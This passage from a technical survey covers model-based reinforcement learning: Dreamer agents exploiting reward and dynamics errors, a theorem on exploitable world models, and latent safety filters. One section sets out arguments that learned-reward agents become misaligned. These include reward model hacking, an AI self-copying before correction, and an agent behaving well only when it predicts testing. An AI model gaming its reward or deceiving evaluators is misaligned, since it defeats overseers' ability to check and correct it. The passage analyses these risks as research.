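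Khassanov proposes three remedies. The first puts more weight on the dynamics loss when the divergence drops below 0.5 nats. Interpolation between the table's rows suggests that this happens after about 150,000 steps, when the gap has already passed 0.1, the level at which Khassanov would start correcting it directly. It's also unclear why the remedy would work. The dynamics loss decreases as the divergence shrinks, so extra weight pushes the divergence down further. And if the agent keeps DreamerV3's free bits, the loss has no gradient at any step where the divergence is below 1 nat. When the average divergence is 0.15 nats, this must be true of at least 85% of steps.

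Another remedy trains five reward heads and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from the imagined reward. If four heads predict 0 and one predicts 1, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so a multiple of 1 lowers the reward to −0.2 and makes the state unattractive. If all five make the same mistake, there is no penalty. Bierling, Pasero and colleagues (2025) do the reverse in *DreamerV3-XP* and give the agent a bonus where an ensemble of world models disagrees about the reward. They report faster learning, particularly with sparse rewards. The bonus makes sense when the agent can check the real reward, but the penalty is the better choice if checking is impossible or dangerous. An ant that has hardly ever found the goal probably needs the bonus more.

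The last remedy replays recorded steps more often when the reward head predicts their reward badly. This would help with rare successes for which the head predicts too little reward, but it can't correct predictions for states the agent never recorded.

Khassanov predicts that the three together would shrink the gap about 14-fold, but this figure comes from a model of their effects, and the test is still under way. Even then, the gap would be about 0.1, more than three times the real reward. A hierarchical agent called THICK had a gap 3.7 times smaller than DreamerV3's, which Khassanov takes as evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on the architecture, though two agents are too few to establish that. The study is by one researcher on one environment, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

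### Random errors and fixed errors

Not every error in the reward is dangerous. Timor and colleagues examined what happens to Reinforce when each observed reward is the true one plus noise:

r̂_t = r_t + η_t

They assume that the noise averages zero and is drawn afresh at every step, independently of the states and actions so far. In Reinforce's gradient, the noise adds terms of the form η ∇_θ ln π_θ(a|s), and because η is independent of the action, these terms average zero. The gradient estimate therefore stays correct on average and only becomes noisier. The extra variance is at most

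σ² H W² / ( K (1−γ)² )

where σ² is the variance of the noise, H the length of a rollout, K the number of rollouts and W² a measure of how large the log-probability gradients get. Twice as many rollouts halve this bound.

If the error is instead a fixed function b(s, a) of the state and action, the average gradient becomes

∇_θ E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ] + ∇_θ E[ Σ_t γ^t b(s_t, a_t) ]

The actor now maximises the true reward plus the error, so it learns to seek out states and actions where b is high.

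Suppose a gentle push is worth 0.5 and a hard push 0.3. If each reward is randomly off by plus or minus 1, averaging 10,000 trials of each push leaves an error of about 0.01, and the gentle push still looks better. If the reward head always overrates the hard push by 0.4, the hard push looks worth 0.7 no matter how many trials are averaged.

A trained reward head's errors are fixed, since it gives the same latent state the same prediction every time. Even if those errors average zero across all states, optimisation leads to a systematic overestimate because it favours actions whose predicted reward is too high. If 100 different pushes are all worth nothing, but their predicted rewards have fixed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking push will seem to be worth about 0.25, and the actor will learn that one.

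Timor and colleagues proved these results for rollouts under the true dynamics, but Dreamer's rollouts also contain errors from its dynamics model. In a separate result, they bound how much reward errors and dynamics errors each contribute to the error in the return. The reward contribution is at most the largest reward error divided by 1−γ, or 333 times that error at DreamerV3's discount. In their synthetic environment, ten times as much data reduced the reward error about ninefold but the dynamics error by only about a fifth. Rewards were easy to learn there because the training samples covered the same situations as the test, whereas in AntMaze almost none of the samples contained a reward.

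### The argument from learned rewards to misalignment

Some alignment researchers expect similar errors to become dangerous in more capable agents, a problem they call reward model hacking. Their argument starts by assuming that the designers have a perfect reward signal, such as careful human judgement, but that consulting it at every step is impractical.

1. The designers train a reward model on a sample of judgements, and the agent maximises its predictions.
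2. The agent can work out sequences of actions that it has never tried.
3. Most conceivable outcomes are unlike anything in the training data, and the reward model probably overrates some of them so much that they score higher than any good outcome.
4. An agent that searches well enough will find these outcomes.
5. Feedback corrects the reward model only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action is irreversible or stops further corrections.

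The third step is uncertain. When researchers search for the image that a classifier considers most dog-like, the result doesn't look like a dog, but reward models may become more robust as they improve. Designers can also penalise unfamiliar outcomes or keep the agent close to known behaviour, as Dreamer 4 does, although this rules out some good new ideas. AntMaze is consistent with the first four steps on a very small scale, but it provides no evidence for the fifth, because a simulated ant that fails can try again.

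In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Steven Byrnes describes a second gap, between the reward and the agent's estimate of it. He assumes that artificial general intelligence will consist of a learned world model, a learned value function and a planner that follows the value function. The programmers write the reward function, which might only check whether somebody is pressing a button. The value function takes the world model's latent variables as input, so it can assign values to ideas that the reward function has never scored, including the idea of changing the reward function.

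Past rewards don't determine how such judgements generalise. A value function that assigns low value to lying and one that assigns low value to getting caught lying can fit the same history of rewards. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug. Taking it would be rewarding, but they avoid it because of their values, so they never receive the reward that could change their minds. Similarly, an AI that judged a plan to copy itself elsewhere as good could carry it out before any reward corrected that judgement.

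People have objected to several parts of this. A value function isn't supposed to equal the reward function, since it estimates the sum of future rewards, and Byrnes accepted that correction. Its estimates should instead be consistent with the rewards and the dynamics, and in unfamiliar states a critic's estimates can still be inconsistent with them. Byrnes also expects the agent to keep learning after deployment, but Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can do all its learning beforehand. That removes some ways for its values to drift, but also the corrections that new experience would bring.

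*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* disputes the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. Reward changes a policy's weights, but the finished policy need not represent reward or want it. This objection applies somewhat to DreamerV3, whose actor picks actions without imagining their results, but less to agents like PlaNet, which search for the actions with the highest predicted reward each time they act.

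A reader commenting on Byrnes's 2025 post suggests, more reassuringly, that an agent that exploits its reward too readily may never become capable. The AntMaze agent fits this description, since pursuing imagined reward left it unable to finish a maze. An agent would be more dangerous if its reward head were accurate enough for it to learn real skills and wrong only in rare situations.

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) argues that world models make both goal misgeneralisation and deception more likely. A world model may learn to predict things that merely accompany reward, such as the lighting, and the agent may then pursue those. An agent that can simulate its evaluators could also predict when they are testing it, behave well then, and pursue another goal at other times. Parmar's experiments add small disturbances to a model's inputs and measure how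 far the effects spread, so they don't show either problem occurring. The paper's example of a robot that repeats a useless movement because its reward head overrates it is hypothetical. Deception of this kind would require both a world model that represents the evaluators and a policy with a goal worth hiding, and Parmar tests for neither.

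## Model exploitation: a ten-hero game and a theorem

In Khassanov's AntMaze runs, either the reward head or the dynamics model could have caused the false rewards. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained an agent without a reward head. A fixed formula computes the reward from the predicted game state, so any false reward must come from a wrong prediction of that state.

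The game is a multiplayer online battle arena. Two teams of five heroes, named radiant and dire, fight over three lanes. Waves of weaker computer-controlled fighters, called creeps, advance along the lanes. Towers defend each team's main building, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. The policy controls all five heroes on one side and plays against a neural network that comes with the game. Kieto counts the game as not won if neither main building falls within 6,000 time steps.

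| | DreamerV3 | Kieto's system |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the world model | Images or sensor readings | Exact state of 206 units, such as heroes, creeps and towers |
| Training of the dynamics model | One step ahead, with a real observation at every step | On its own predictions, over spans of up to 4,096 steps |
| Length of an imagined rollout | 15 steps | 1,400 steps |
| Reward in a rollout | Learned reward head | Fixed formula |
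| Method for training the actor | Reinforce | PPO |

The state includes each unit's position, health and ability timers. Hand-written rules create new creeps and calculate a hero's level, but the model has to learn movement, damage, deaths and tower destruction. PPO, which is related to Reinforce, limits how far one update can change the policy.

The policy trains only on imagined rollouts. Kieto used real games to retrain the world model and to choose between versions of the policy, then measured the final win rates on separate games not used for any decision.

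### Real wins fall and the model doesn't show it

The policy won no real games when trained on short imagined episodes with the game's own reward. Longer episodes, a large reward for winning and a few other changes raised its success rate as Radiant to 33.7%. One of those changes halved the reward for experience, the points that heroes collect for killing creeps, because the model predicted too much experience.

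Further training made the policy worse. In two runs, the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and the two runs needed nine resets in total. One run's learning rate was six times the other's, but the lower rate did not delay the collapse. Both runs were already retraining the world model on the policy's newest games, so fresh data alone did not prevent the collapse.

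Kieto checked which measurements had followed the real wins during the collapse in the slower run.

| Measurement | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Reward in the model | 0.23 |
| Experience in the model | 0.29 |
| Hero deaths in the model | 0.16 |
| Towers in the model | −0.10 |
| Entropy of the policy | −0.37 |
| Kills in real games | 0.84 |
| Deaths in real games | 0.82 |

The correlation with deaths is positive, even though a losing team would normally die more, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The heroes killed less, died less and won less, and games ran to the time limit.

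Kieto concludes that exploitation is invisible from inside the model, which is a strong claim to base on a handful of measurements from one run. Disagreement between several critics, for example, might have given a warning. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) found that when a simulated dog had to run, episodes with more disagreement among five critics had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93. These were episodes of trained agents, however, so it's unknown whether disagreement would also reveal a collapse during training.

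### Why avoiding fights looked good

The reward formula gave points for experience, kills and damage to towers, and at that stage it subtracted points when a hero died. A hero can collect experience from creeps without much danger, and the model predicted too much experience.

Suppose a minute of fighting earns 3 points for kills and tower damage and loses 1.5 for deaths, a net gain of 1.5. A minute of killing creeps earns 1 point for experience, so fighting is better. If the model predicts twice the real amount of experience, killing creeps appears to earn 2 points, and PPO will train the heroes to avoid the enemy. Halving the reward for experience would fix this example, but not cases where the model overestimates experience by more than a factor of two.

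Kieto tested parts of this explanation by continuing from the same policy with one change at a time, using only one run per change. Removing the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, so the penalty contributed but was not the whole cause. Removing the entropy bonus made no difference.

Even after retraining, the model predicted only 42% as many hero deaths as occurred in the final policy's games, which complicates the explanation. This error should make fighting look safer than it is and so push the policy toward fighting, opposite to the other error. Which error had more effect presumably depended on the size of the death penalty.

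The correlations also compare reward in the model with wins in the real game, not with the reward the same formula would have given in real games. A policy that avoids fights might have scored fairly well there too, in which case the reward formula would be part of the problem.

### Fresh games and an anchor

The repaired system runs four processes at once. One retrains the world model, taking a quarter of each batch from the current policy's hundred most recent real games. Another trains the policy in the newest version of the model. A third plays real games to supply data, and the last tests every new policy in 60 real games per side.

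The system also keeps the policy close to an anchor, the version that has done best in real games so far, by adding a penalty to the policy's loss:

0.3 · KL( π_anchor ‖ π )

Dreamer 4 uses a similar penalty with the two policies in the opposite order, which mainly discourages actions that the cloned policy rarely takes. Kieto's order mainly penalises a policy for dropping actions that the anchor takes. Kieto's order is probably better when the risk is that the heroes stop fighting, although the study did not compare the two orders.

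A new policy replaces the anchor only if it wins at least nine more games out of 300 as Radiant on fresh random seeds. With the anchor in place and the death penalty removed, the run never needed a reset, and new policies replaced the anchor four times in 69 updates.

| Version of the system | Real games won as radiant |
|---|---|
| Short episodes with the game's own reward | 0% |
| Long episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
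| More computers for training the policy | 5.7% |
| Experience reward halved, extra rewards for progress | 33.7% |
| World model retrained on fresh games | 53.0% |
| Anchor added, death penalty removed | 70.2% |

The policy never won as dire. The game heavily favours radiant when this opponent plays, since radiant won all 300 games between the opponent's network and itself. An untrained policy won no games, so playing as radiant isn't enough to win. The trained policy is still weaker than the opponent's network, taking about 5,540 steps per game as radiant compared with the network's 2,270.

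Retraining the world model clearly improved its predictions. Kieto recorded 100 real games played by the final policy and started each model from many points in those games. None of the models had trained on them.

| | Before the loop | After the loop | Predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in hero position after 200 steps (cells) | 22.8 | 9.7 | 28.5 |
| Error in hero health after 200 steps | 127.5 | 69.4 | 104.9 |
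| Error in tower health after 200 steps | 87.0 | 42.7 | 48.8 |
| Predicted tower falls for each real one | 1.79 | 1.16 | – |

The old model predicted the right number of tower falls on the games it had originally trained on, but overpredicted them by a factor of 1.79 on the final policy's games. Its health predictions on those games were also less accurate than assuming that health would not change. A test on the original data would not have revealed these errors.

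To measure how much the better model helped, Kieto froze both versions and trained the same policy in each for 40 updates. The policy started at 53% and, averaged over two runs per model, ended at 49.0% with the old model and 58.2% with the new one. The difference of 9.2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 14.7. This is good evidence that repairing the model helped, though the repair accounts for only part of the improvement.

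The method saves little real experience. The loop played about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between policies, and used about 0.2 billion real steps and 0.5 billion imagined ones. The main training runs also used only one random seed each.

### Skills missing from the model

The final policy wins in an unusual way. It destroyed 9.95 towers per game, while the opponent's network destroyed 6.2 when it played radiant. But the policy's heroes died 3.3 times for every kill, and they were close to two or more teammates only 9% of the time, compared with 54% for the network's heroes.

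These habits largely match what the model can predict. It predicts about the right number of tower falls, but only 17% as many stuns as occur, and almost never at the right moment. The policy therefore has little opportunity to learn to use stuns when it trains in the model. A stun preceded 7% of enemy deaths in the policy's games, compared with 26% in the network's.

Kieto infers that a policy's skill at each part of the game is limited by how well the model represents that part. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it by improving the model's stuns and checking whether the policy starts using them. The policy already spread its heroes out this way before the loop began, when the model was much worse.

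### A definition of exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a definition that fits this collapse. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment, and let Ĵ(π) be its expected return when the learned dynamics model replaces the real dynamics. The reward function is the same in both. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′)  and  Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

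In other words, the model ranks two policies in the wrong order. In Take Cover, for example, a policy that tries to make fireballs vanish could score higher in the model than one that dodges them, but lower in the real game. A model that overestimates every return by the same amount is wrong but not exploitable, because the order of the policies stays the same.

The main theorem is that almost every imperfect model is exploitable. The only exceptions are when all policies have the same return under either the real or the learned dynamics, or when both dynamics rank all policies identically. The theorem assumes that the designer's set of allowed policies includes at least one policy together with every small variation in its action probabilities.

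The result still holds if the agent can choose only from policies whose return is within some small distance of the best possible, or only from policies that are almost deterministic.

### The idea of the proof

A policy in a finite environment is a list of action probabilities, one for each state and action. For a given policy, the expected returns V from all the states satisfy

V = r_π + γ P_π V

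where r_π contains the average reward in each state and P_π the probabilities of moving between states. Solving these linear equations gives each return as a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The return therefore has a gradient at every policy that gives each action some probability, and this gradient shows which small changes to the policy increase the return fastest.

If the gradients of J and Ĵ at the same policy point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the real return and lowers the predicted one. Ranking by predicted return then puts the old and new policies in the wrong order.

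Suppose the robot's policy has two adjustable numbers, the probability of a hard push when the cup is full and the probability when it is half empty. Near the current policy, the real return rises at a rate of 3 per unit increase in the first probability and 1 per unit increase in the second. In the model, these rates are 3 and 1.1. The model is almost right, but if the first probability rises by 0.0035 and the second falls by 0.01, the real return rises by 0.0105 − 0.01 = 0.0005 while the predicted return falls by 0.011 − 0.0105 = 0.0005.

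In the remaining case, the two gradients point the same way throughout the small region. Because the returns are ratios of polynomials, their gradients must then stay aligned across the whole space of policies. Policies with the same real return also form a connected set, so any one of them can be gradually changed into any other while the real return stays fixed. Because the gradients are aligned, the predicted return stays fixed too. The predicted return therefore depends only on the real return and always rises with it, so both dynamics rank all policies identically, which is one of the excluded cases.

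The cup example also shows that the theorem implies little about harm. The theorem guarantees that a badly ranked pair exists, but the pair may differ by only 0.0005 and may never come up in training.

### Relation to reward hacking

The definition adapts one for reward hacking that Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. Their definition keeps the dynamics fixed and compares two reward functions, such as the designer's intended reward and a simpler substitute. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Errors in Dreamer's reward head fall under the reward-hacking definition, because the theorem about dynamics assumes that the reward is correct.

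Skalse and colleagues had already proved that reward hacking is unavoidable on large sets of policies. Their proof doesn't carry over directly to model exploitation, because the return is linear in the rewards but nonlinear in the transition probabilities. The newer proof uses only the gradients of the returns, so it covers both cases.

Every case of model exploitation can be turned into one of reward hacking by defining a new reward from the two misranked policies. For each combination of state and action, the new reward is how often the worse policy visits it in the real environment minus how often the better policy does, with later visits given less weight. The worse policy scores higher on this reward, so the new reward and the original are hackable.

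An error in the dynamics can't always reproduce the effect of an error in the reward. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for every left push and another gives 1 for every right push, whatever the state. The two functions rank policies differently, but no error in the dynamics could cause that difference, since the next state never affects the reward.

The two problems also differ when the designer allows only a fixed, finite list of policies. Under mild conditions, there is always a substitute reward that differs meaningfully from the original and still can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions don't guarantee such a substitute for dynamics models. In its counterexample, every possible dynamics model ranks the three allowed policies identically. This makes exploitation impossible, so the counterexample doesn't suggest that short lists of policies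 are dangerous.

### The safe horizon

Small errors in ranking may not matter, so the same work defines a weaker version. A model is ε-exploitable if, of two policies, one has a return more than ε higher in the model and the other has a return more than ε higher in reality.

Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. For every state and action, the probability that the model gives to any set of next states is then within δ of the real one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model cannot be ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no longer than

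H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

The proof starts from a known bound B on how far a policy's predicted return can be from its real return. Suppose one policy's predicted return is more than ε higher than another's, but its real return is more than ε lower. Then the errors in the two predictions add up to more than 2ε. Neither error can exceed B, so B is greater than ε. H is the horizon at which B equals ε.

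With ε = 1 the formula simplifies to

H = 1 + 1/√δ

If δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/0.1 = 11 steps. For a required horizon H, the largest allowed error is δ = 1/(H − 1)². For DreamerV3's horizon of 333 steps, this limit is about 0.000009.

| γ | Effective horizon | Largest δ for ε = 1 | Largest δ if ε is 10% of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.0028 | 0.0058 |
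| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00010 | 0.0011 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.000009 | 0.00033 |

The last column allows errors of 10% of the maximum return, because ε = 1 becomes a stricter standard as the horizon grows. With a reward of up to 1 per step, the maximum return is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 333 at γ = 0.997. The 10% allowance makes the requirement for DreamerV3 about 37 times looser, but the model's transition probabilities must still be accurate to within 0.033 percentage points everywhere.

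An example shows why a longer horizon needs so much more accuracy. Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step until it drops the cup, and nothing afterwards. It never drops the cup when holding it by the handle, but has a 1% chance of dropping it at each step when holding it by the rim. The model swaps the two grips, so δ = 0.01. With a horizon of 11 steps, the handle grip is actually worth 11 and the rim grip 10, so a robot that follows the model loses 1. With a horizon of 333 steps, the grips are worth 333 and 77, and the robot loses more than three quarters of its return.

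For Dreamer, the formula is more useful as a warning about long horizons than as a test. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, but Dreamer's memory consists of continuous numbers. Also, δ is the worst error anywhere, including in states the agent never visits. A model that is completely wrong about one corner of the table has δ = 1 and a safe horizon of 2 steps at ε = 1, however accurate it is elsewhere. An engineer can't measure this error from recordings that don't include that corner.

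The formula also doesn't give the frequency of harm. Within the safe horizon, the predicted return for each policy is off by at most ε, so an agent that trusts the model's ranking of two policies can lose at most 2ε. Beyond that horizon, some models with the same δ are ε-exploitable, as in the grips example, but a particular model may not be, and even if it is, the actor may never find the exploit.

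### How far short rollouts protect Dreamer

DreamerV3's short rollouts don't help it under the theorem, because the formula uses the effective horizon of 333 steps, not the rollout length of 15.

In practice, short rollouts seem to help. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced MBPO, recommends short rollouts that branch from real states. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a policy's returns in the model closely followed its real returns, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but the policy learned better from shorter ones.

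DreamerV3 may benefit in the same way. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, trained its actor to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. The return was about 955 with 15-step rollouts, but with 64-step rollouts it was about 400 and training was unstable. They don't claim that errors in the model caused the difference, since long rollouts can make Dreamer's training unstable for other reasons.

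Even a few imagined steps can be too many for a poor model. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared a world model's predictions for driving with what happened when the car took the same actions. The average error in the predicted reward rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth.

Spieler and Behnke report a more reassuring result with a Dreamer world model. Their agent improves the policy's proposed actions using gradients from the world model, carries out the first one, and plans again. On Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the short planning horizon and constant replanning prevented exploitation.

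This is a counterexample to the idea that an agent will always exploit its model severely, but a limited one. The agent averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 on Acrobot, so it had not found much reward, real or imagined. Standard Dreamer also doesn't replan when it acts. In the dog-running task, where Spieler and Behnke used a different world model, the critic overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them later.

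Short rollouts have a cost of their own, because they make the agent rely more on its critic. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write the target for a rollout of H steps as

Σ_{j=0}^{H−1} γ^j r̂_{t+j+1} + γ^H Q

where r̂ is a predicted reward and Q is the critic's estimate at the end. They argue that Q is often the less trustworthy part. At DreamerV3's discount, Q has a weight of 0.96 after 15 steps, 0.83 after 64 and 0.21 after 512.

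*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that short rollouts can ruin training even with perfect dynamics. In a simple environment with the true transition function, cutting rollouts off after 10 steps instead of 30 made the critic's value estimates explode. The agent could reach some states only at the very end of a rollout, so training used the critic's values for those states but never corrected them. Correcting the estimates at only these states solved the problem.

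Dreamer agents up to DreamerV3 have some protection against model exploitation. If the actor heads for an overvalued state and can reach it in the real environment, the state ends up in the recordings, and later rollouts start from there. Dreamer 4 lacks this protection because it learns only from existing recordings.

Ni and colleagues use long rollouts to learn from recordings. They train several dynamics models and stop a rollout when their predictions differ too much, typically after 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, their agent matched the leading methods that penalise unfamiliar actions and set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because the critic overestimated returns. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that longer rollouts produced better robot policies within the range it tested, possibly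 because more of them lasted long enough to succeed and earn the reward.

The best rollout length therefore depends on whether the dynamics model or the critic is less reliable. DreamerV3's 15-step rollouts limit how far the predicted states can drift, which makes a collapse like the one in the ten-hero game less likely. They do little to prevent errors close to the recorded states or in the critic, and DreamerV3 still learned to pursue false rewards in AntMaze.

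### Repairing the model with preferences

Real experience can correct a model, but collecting it may be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the model with people's judgement instead. Most people can't demonstrate how to control a robot, but they can easily tell that a cup shouldn't pass through a wall. Bhamidipaty also worked on the exploitability theorem.

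The method presents two imagined transitions, and a person chooses the more realistic one. The wording of the question matters because a person asked to judge success instead might prefer a rollout in which the agent walks through a maze wall and reaches the goal early, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

Let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the dynamics model gives to a transition σ. Training treats the probability that a person prefers σ⁰ to σ¹ as

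P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( ℓ(σ¹) − ℓ(σ⁰) ) )

and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more likely. Suppose that after a hard push the model gives an upright cup a probability of 0.8 and a tipped cup 0.2. The formula then predicts a 20% chance that a person will find the tipped cup more realistic. If the person does choose it, training raises the probability of tipping.

Each answer carries little information. Bhamidipaty and colleagues used a million answers to train models from scratch, and in a maze the errors were comparable to those from training on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and collects answers mainly about situations in which several copies of the model make different predictions. The table shows how many transitions the models predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes, after 1,600 answers.

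| Maze | Before repair | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while random questions made it worse, probably by overwriting some correct predictions.

In these experiments a program, rather than people, gave all the answers. It knew the true transitions and made no mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured how accurate the models became, but not whether policies trained in them did better in the real environment. A more accurate model may not produce a better policy, because a few remaining errors can still mislead the policy. If a maze model is certain of a wrong transition, δ is 1 whether it gets 3% or 12% of its transitions wrong.

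Choosing questions by disagreement can also miss an error that all the copies share. Training on people's choices can make the model underestimate rare outcomes. If a push tips the cup 10% of the time but people always choose the upright cup as more realistic, training will keep lowering the predicted probability of a spill towards zero.

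## Safety constraints in latent space: costs, filters and missing variables

A world model that underestimates spills does the most harm when engineers rely on it to prevent them. The two main methods are to train the agent to keep the predicted cost of accidents below a limit, or to leave the agent as it is and add a latent safety filter, a monitor that overrides any action the world model predicts will lead to failure. Both need a latent state that distinguishes safe situations from dangerous ones.

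### A limit on imagined cost

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost signal to DreamerV3 alongside the reward. The environment returns this cost at each step, for example 1 when the robot hits an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A cost head predicts it from the latent state, and a cost critic estimates future costs. The cost head's loss is part of the world-model loss, so its prediction errors also change the encoder.

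The agent maximises its expected return J_R while keeping its expected cost J_C below a limit b. A Lagrange multiplier λ combines the two:

max_π min_{λ≥0} J_R(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − b )

The multiplier sets the weight of the penalty for accidents. Training raises the multiplier when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

Suppose a fast push earns a return of 0.9 and spills the water 10% of the time, while a gentle push earns 0.7 and spills it 1% of the time. Each spill has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.05. Each push is scored by its return minus λ times the difference between its expected cost and the limit. The fast push scores 0.9 − 0.05λ and the gentle one 0.7 + 0.04λ, so the agent switches to the gentle push once λ exceeds about 2.2.

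If the cost head predicts that the fast push will cause a spill only 4% of the time, that push appears to meet the limit. One version of SafeDreamer adjusts λ using the costs of real episodes, which would reveal the error. Another version trains an actor in imagination and adjusts λ using imagined costs, so it can't respond to the error until new recordings have corrected the cost head.

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles. After 2 million steps on five tasks with camera images, the version with the trained actor earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, a safety-oriented agent built on the first Dreamer, with 94.3% less cost. In a car-racing game with a cost for every step on which a wheel skidded, DreamerV3 scored 775 with a cost of 580, and SafeDreamer scored 763 with a cost of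 0.04. The reward fell proportionally more on a racetrack with barriers, from 32.2 to 25.3, as the cost fell from 56 to 0.4.

For the image tasks, Huang and colleagues usually set the limit at 2 instead of 0. The cost head and critic predict small costs even in completely safe states, so with a limit of 0 the planning version might reject every plan.

The cost signal alone was not enough to train the encoder. When Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss on one task, the cost did not fall. DreamerV3's ablation had a similar result for rewards. Accidents are also rare, so the cost signal is sparse.

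*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a control actor, which maximises reward, and a safe actor, which minimises cost and imitates the control actor where it can. Before each action, the agent imagines what the control actor would do over the next few steps and adds up the predicted costs. If the total exceeds the budget, the safe actor takes over.

On two tasks where the agent drives in a circle without crossing a boundary, the cost fell nearly to zero within a million steps, while the model-free agents in the comparison trained for 10 million. Oseni and colleagues reported results only for the easiest of the three boundary layouts and did not compare their agent with SafeDreamer, so it's unclear whether the second actor is an improvement.

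### A filter that looks for the worst moment

A limit on average cost allows occasional accidents. With a limit of 0.05 spills per episode, the robot may spill the water in one episode out of 20. A latent safety filter is stricter because it is based on the worst moment of a trajectory instead of the total cost.

The filter starts with a failure classifier ℓ(z), whose output is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. Designers train it on labelled recordings, so they don't need a formula for the failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lists spilling the contents of a soft bag and toppling a structure among the failures such filters have handled.

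The classifier describes only the present, and a cup sliding towards the edge of a table hasn't fallen yet. The filter therefore also learns a safety value V, which satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(z_t) = (1−γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ ℓ(z_t), max_a E[ V(z_{t+1}) ] }

The minimum takes the worse of the present state and the best future the robot can still reach. When γ is close to 1, the first term almost disappears, and V is roughly the lowest classifier output along the safest available path. A negative V means the robot can no longer avoid failure. Because V uses a minimum, many good steps cannot make up for one disaster, as they could in an ordinary return.

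Suppose the classifier's output for the sliding cup is 0.8. If braking now leads to outputs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the value is 0.2. If the robot waits one step, the output falls to 0.5, and braking then leads to 0.1 and −0.2. The value is now −0.2, even though the cup is still on the table.

Reinforcement learning inside the world model trains a value function and a fallback policy meant to keep the value high. At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If the value of that state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

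The filter can monitor any policy, including one trained without a world model. Agrawal and colleagues also made the constraint adjustable, so a user can specify a failure with a picture. A robot arm sweeping clutter off a table can then avoid different regions at different times. For a given constraint, the adjustable filter performed about as well as one trained for that constraint alone.

Switching abruptly between two policies can disrupt the task, so *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) corrects actions smoothly instead. A filter can also misclassify an unfamiliar danger as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this problem.

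### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

Even in familiar situations, the sensors may not record what the filter needs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two forms of this problem. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the robot is violating the constraint now. In a prediction gap, they show a failure once it has happened but don't give enough information to predict it.

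Kim and colleagues created an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must not get hotter than 72°C, but a colour camera doesn't measure temperature. They trained Dreamer world models on 180 recordings of a person controlling the arm to lift the pan, with failure labels from an infrared camera. The filter that received both colour and infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the filter that received only colour images left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

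A simulation suggests why. A vehicle heats up inside a hot region but looks burnt in the colour images only after it leaves. The fallback policy trained on those images stopped the vehicle inside the region. The world model never predicted an image of a burnt vehicle while the vehicle stayed there, so overheating counted as safe.

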